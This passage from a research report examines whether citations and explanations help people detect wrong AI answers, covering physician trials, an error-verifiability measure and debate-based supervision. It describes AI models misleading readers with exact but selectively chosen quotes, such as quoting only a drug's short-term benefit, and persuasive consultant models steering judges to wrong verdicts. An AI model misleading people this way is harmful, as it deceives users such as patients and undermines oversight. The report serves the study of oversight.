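The urologists also trusted UroBot more than the other system. But UroBot searches the medical literature before it answers, so the two systems differed in much more than how they displayed sources. Some of that extra trust was deserved, because UroBot was right more often. The average preference doesn't show whether the urologists also trusted the 27% of its recommendations that were wrong, which is the important question for safety.

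Trust can rise even when readers absorb very little of the evidence. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw information about the quality of a model that predicted outcomes for cancer patients. They then rated the model as more reliable, but most couldn't describe how it had been validated.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

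The table covers the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The passages were real extracts from guidelines and a textbook, so a check for verbatim wording would have passed them all. The study required the physicians to rate every passage, so they hadn't skipped the evidence.

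Deferring to CORA was still sensible on average, because it was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the middle column (84%). The physicians had difficulty recognizing the 23 cases it got wrong.

These results have important limits. The figure for resisting wrong advice rests on only 23 decisions. The researchers didn't control which passages seemed supportive, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its passages more generously. Nobody saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations, the answer itself or a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did isolate the effect of citations, and it found that even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' stated trust in an answer.

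### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure of how well an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability. A rater first judges an answer without its explanation, which produces four groups of cases: right answers that the rater accepts or rejects, and wrong answers that the rater accepts or rejects. The measure, $v_{\text{bal}}$, is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups with equal weight:

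$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\,(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4),$$

where each *a* is the share of cases in one group that the rater judges correctly after reading the explanation.

The equal weights matter because most answers from a good model are right. If 90% are right, a rater who accepts everything is 90% accurate without detecting any errors. The table shows the scores on this measure for that rater and for one who ignores explanations.

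| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Accuracy of a rater who then accepts everything | Accuracy of a rater who never changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0% | 100% |
| Right | Rejected | 100% | 0% |
| Right | Accepted | 100% | 100% |
| $v_{\text{bal}}$ | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both score 0.5, the same as guessing. A score of 1 means the rater reaches the right verdict in every case after reading the explanation.

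In a study with 19 undergraduates, explanations didn't help the students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. They judged 83.6% correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference of about four judgments out of 152 that could easily be chance. Explanations raised language models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when the models had to give a verdict right away, but models that could reason briefly first did equally well without an explanation (85.0%).

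All the other tests used language models as raters, and they show that better models don't give more useful explanations. Among seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest $v_{\text{bal}}$, mainly because raters found their wrong answers harder to spot. Training on preferred answers can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Before this stage of training, explanations from one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, helped raters spot 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, compared with 60.2% afterward.

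Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did adding hedges where the model was least confident. Two methods did, and both add information that the original explanation lacks:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares the explanation with other answers to the same question and rewrites it to point out where they disagree. It raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08 on mathematics but had no consistent effect on factual questions.
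- **Oracle-rephrase** splits the explanation into single claims, has a stronger model check each one, and adds a note beside any claim with a problem. It raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions.

The gains are modest, and nobody has tested whether they carry over to human readers. Oracle-rephrase also relies on a checker stronger than the model that wrote the answer, which isn't available when supervising the strongest model. Zhu, Truong and colleagues didn't try it, but a database lookup could replace this checker for claims that have a record, since it doesn't need to be more capable than the model it checks.

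### True quotes chosen to mislead

Marks may help judges supervise stronger models because persuasion has no effect on a string comparison. No model, however capable, can get an invented sentence past the check, so the judge can concentrate on what the real sentences mean. In the story experiments, judges who saw only quotes were highly accurate, which fits this argument.

The main objection is that a model can mislead without inventing anything. Suppose a trial report says, "Veltarin reduced migraine days at week 4. By week 24 the groups did not differ." A patient asks whether the drug is worth taking long term, and the model quotes only the first sentence. The quote is exact and supports the claim that the drug worked at week 4. The patient's mistaken conclusion isn't stated in the answer, so a program can't check it. In the study by Venkit and colleagues, 19 of the 21 participants complained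 of a similar problem in real products, saying the tools picked out only the information that suited the question.

In a debate, an opponent can answer by quoting the second sentence, and software can confirm that quote too. The story experiments suggest that this reply makes a large difference. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive debaters, but less accurate when they selected for more persuasive consultants, even though software checked the consultants' quotes as well. Language model judges scored only 54% with a consultant, barely better than chance.

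An ordinary chatbot is closer to the consultant, because nobody argues the other side. But it is usually meant to give the right answer, so consultancy is a pessimistic model of it. A developer could borrow the useful part of debate by having a second model search the same source for the strongest passage against the answer, then showing both quotes. This would take more compute. Debate didn't reliably help language model judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, so this approach seems more promising for human readers.

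On current evidence, checked quotes make a weak judge more accurate when an opponent can read the same source. For a single model's answers, links to the data save time, but citations raise trust whether or not the answer is right. Any label on such an answer should therefore describe the specific check it passed. For example, a doctor is less likely to be misled by "these words appear in the guideline" than by "verified".
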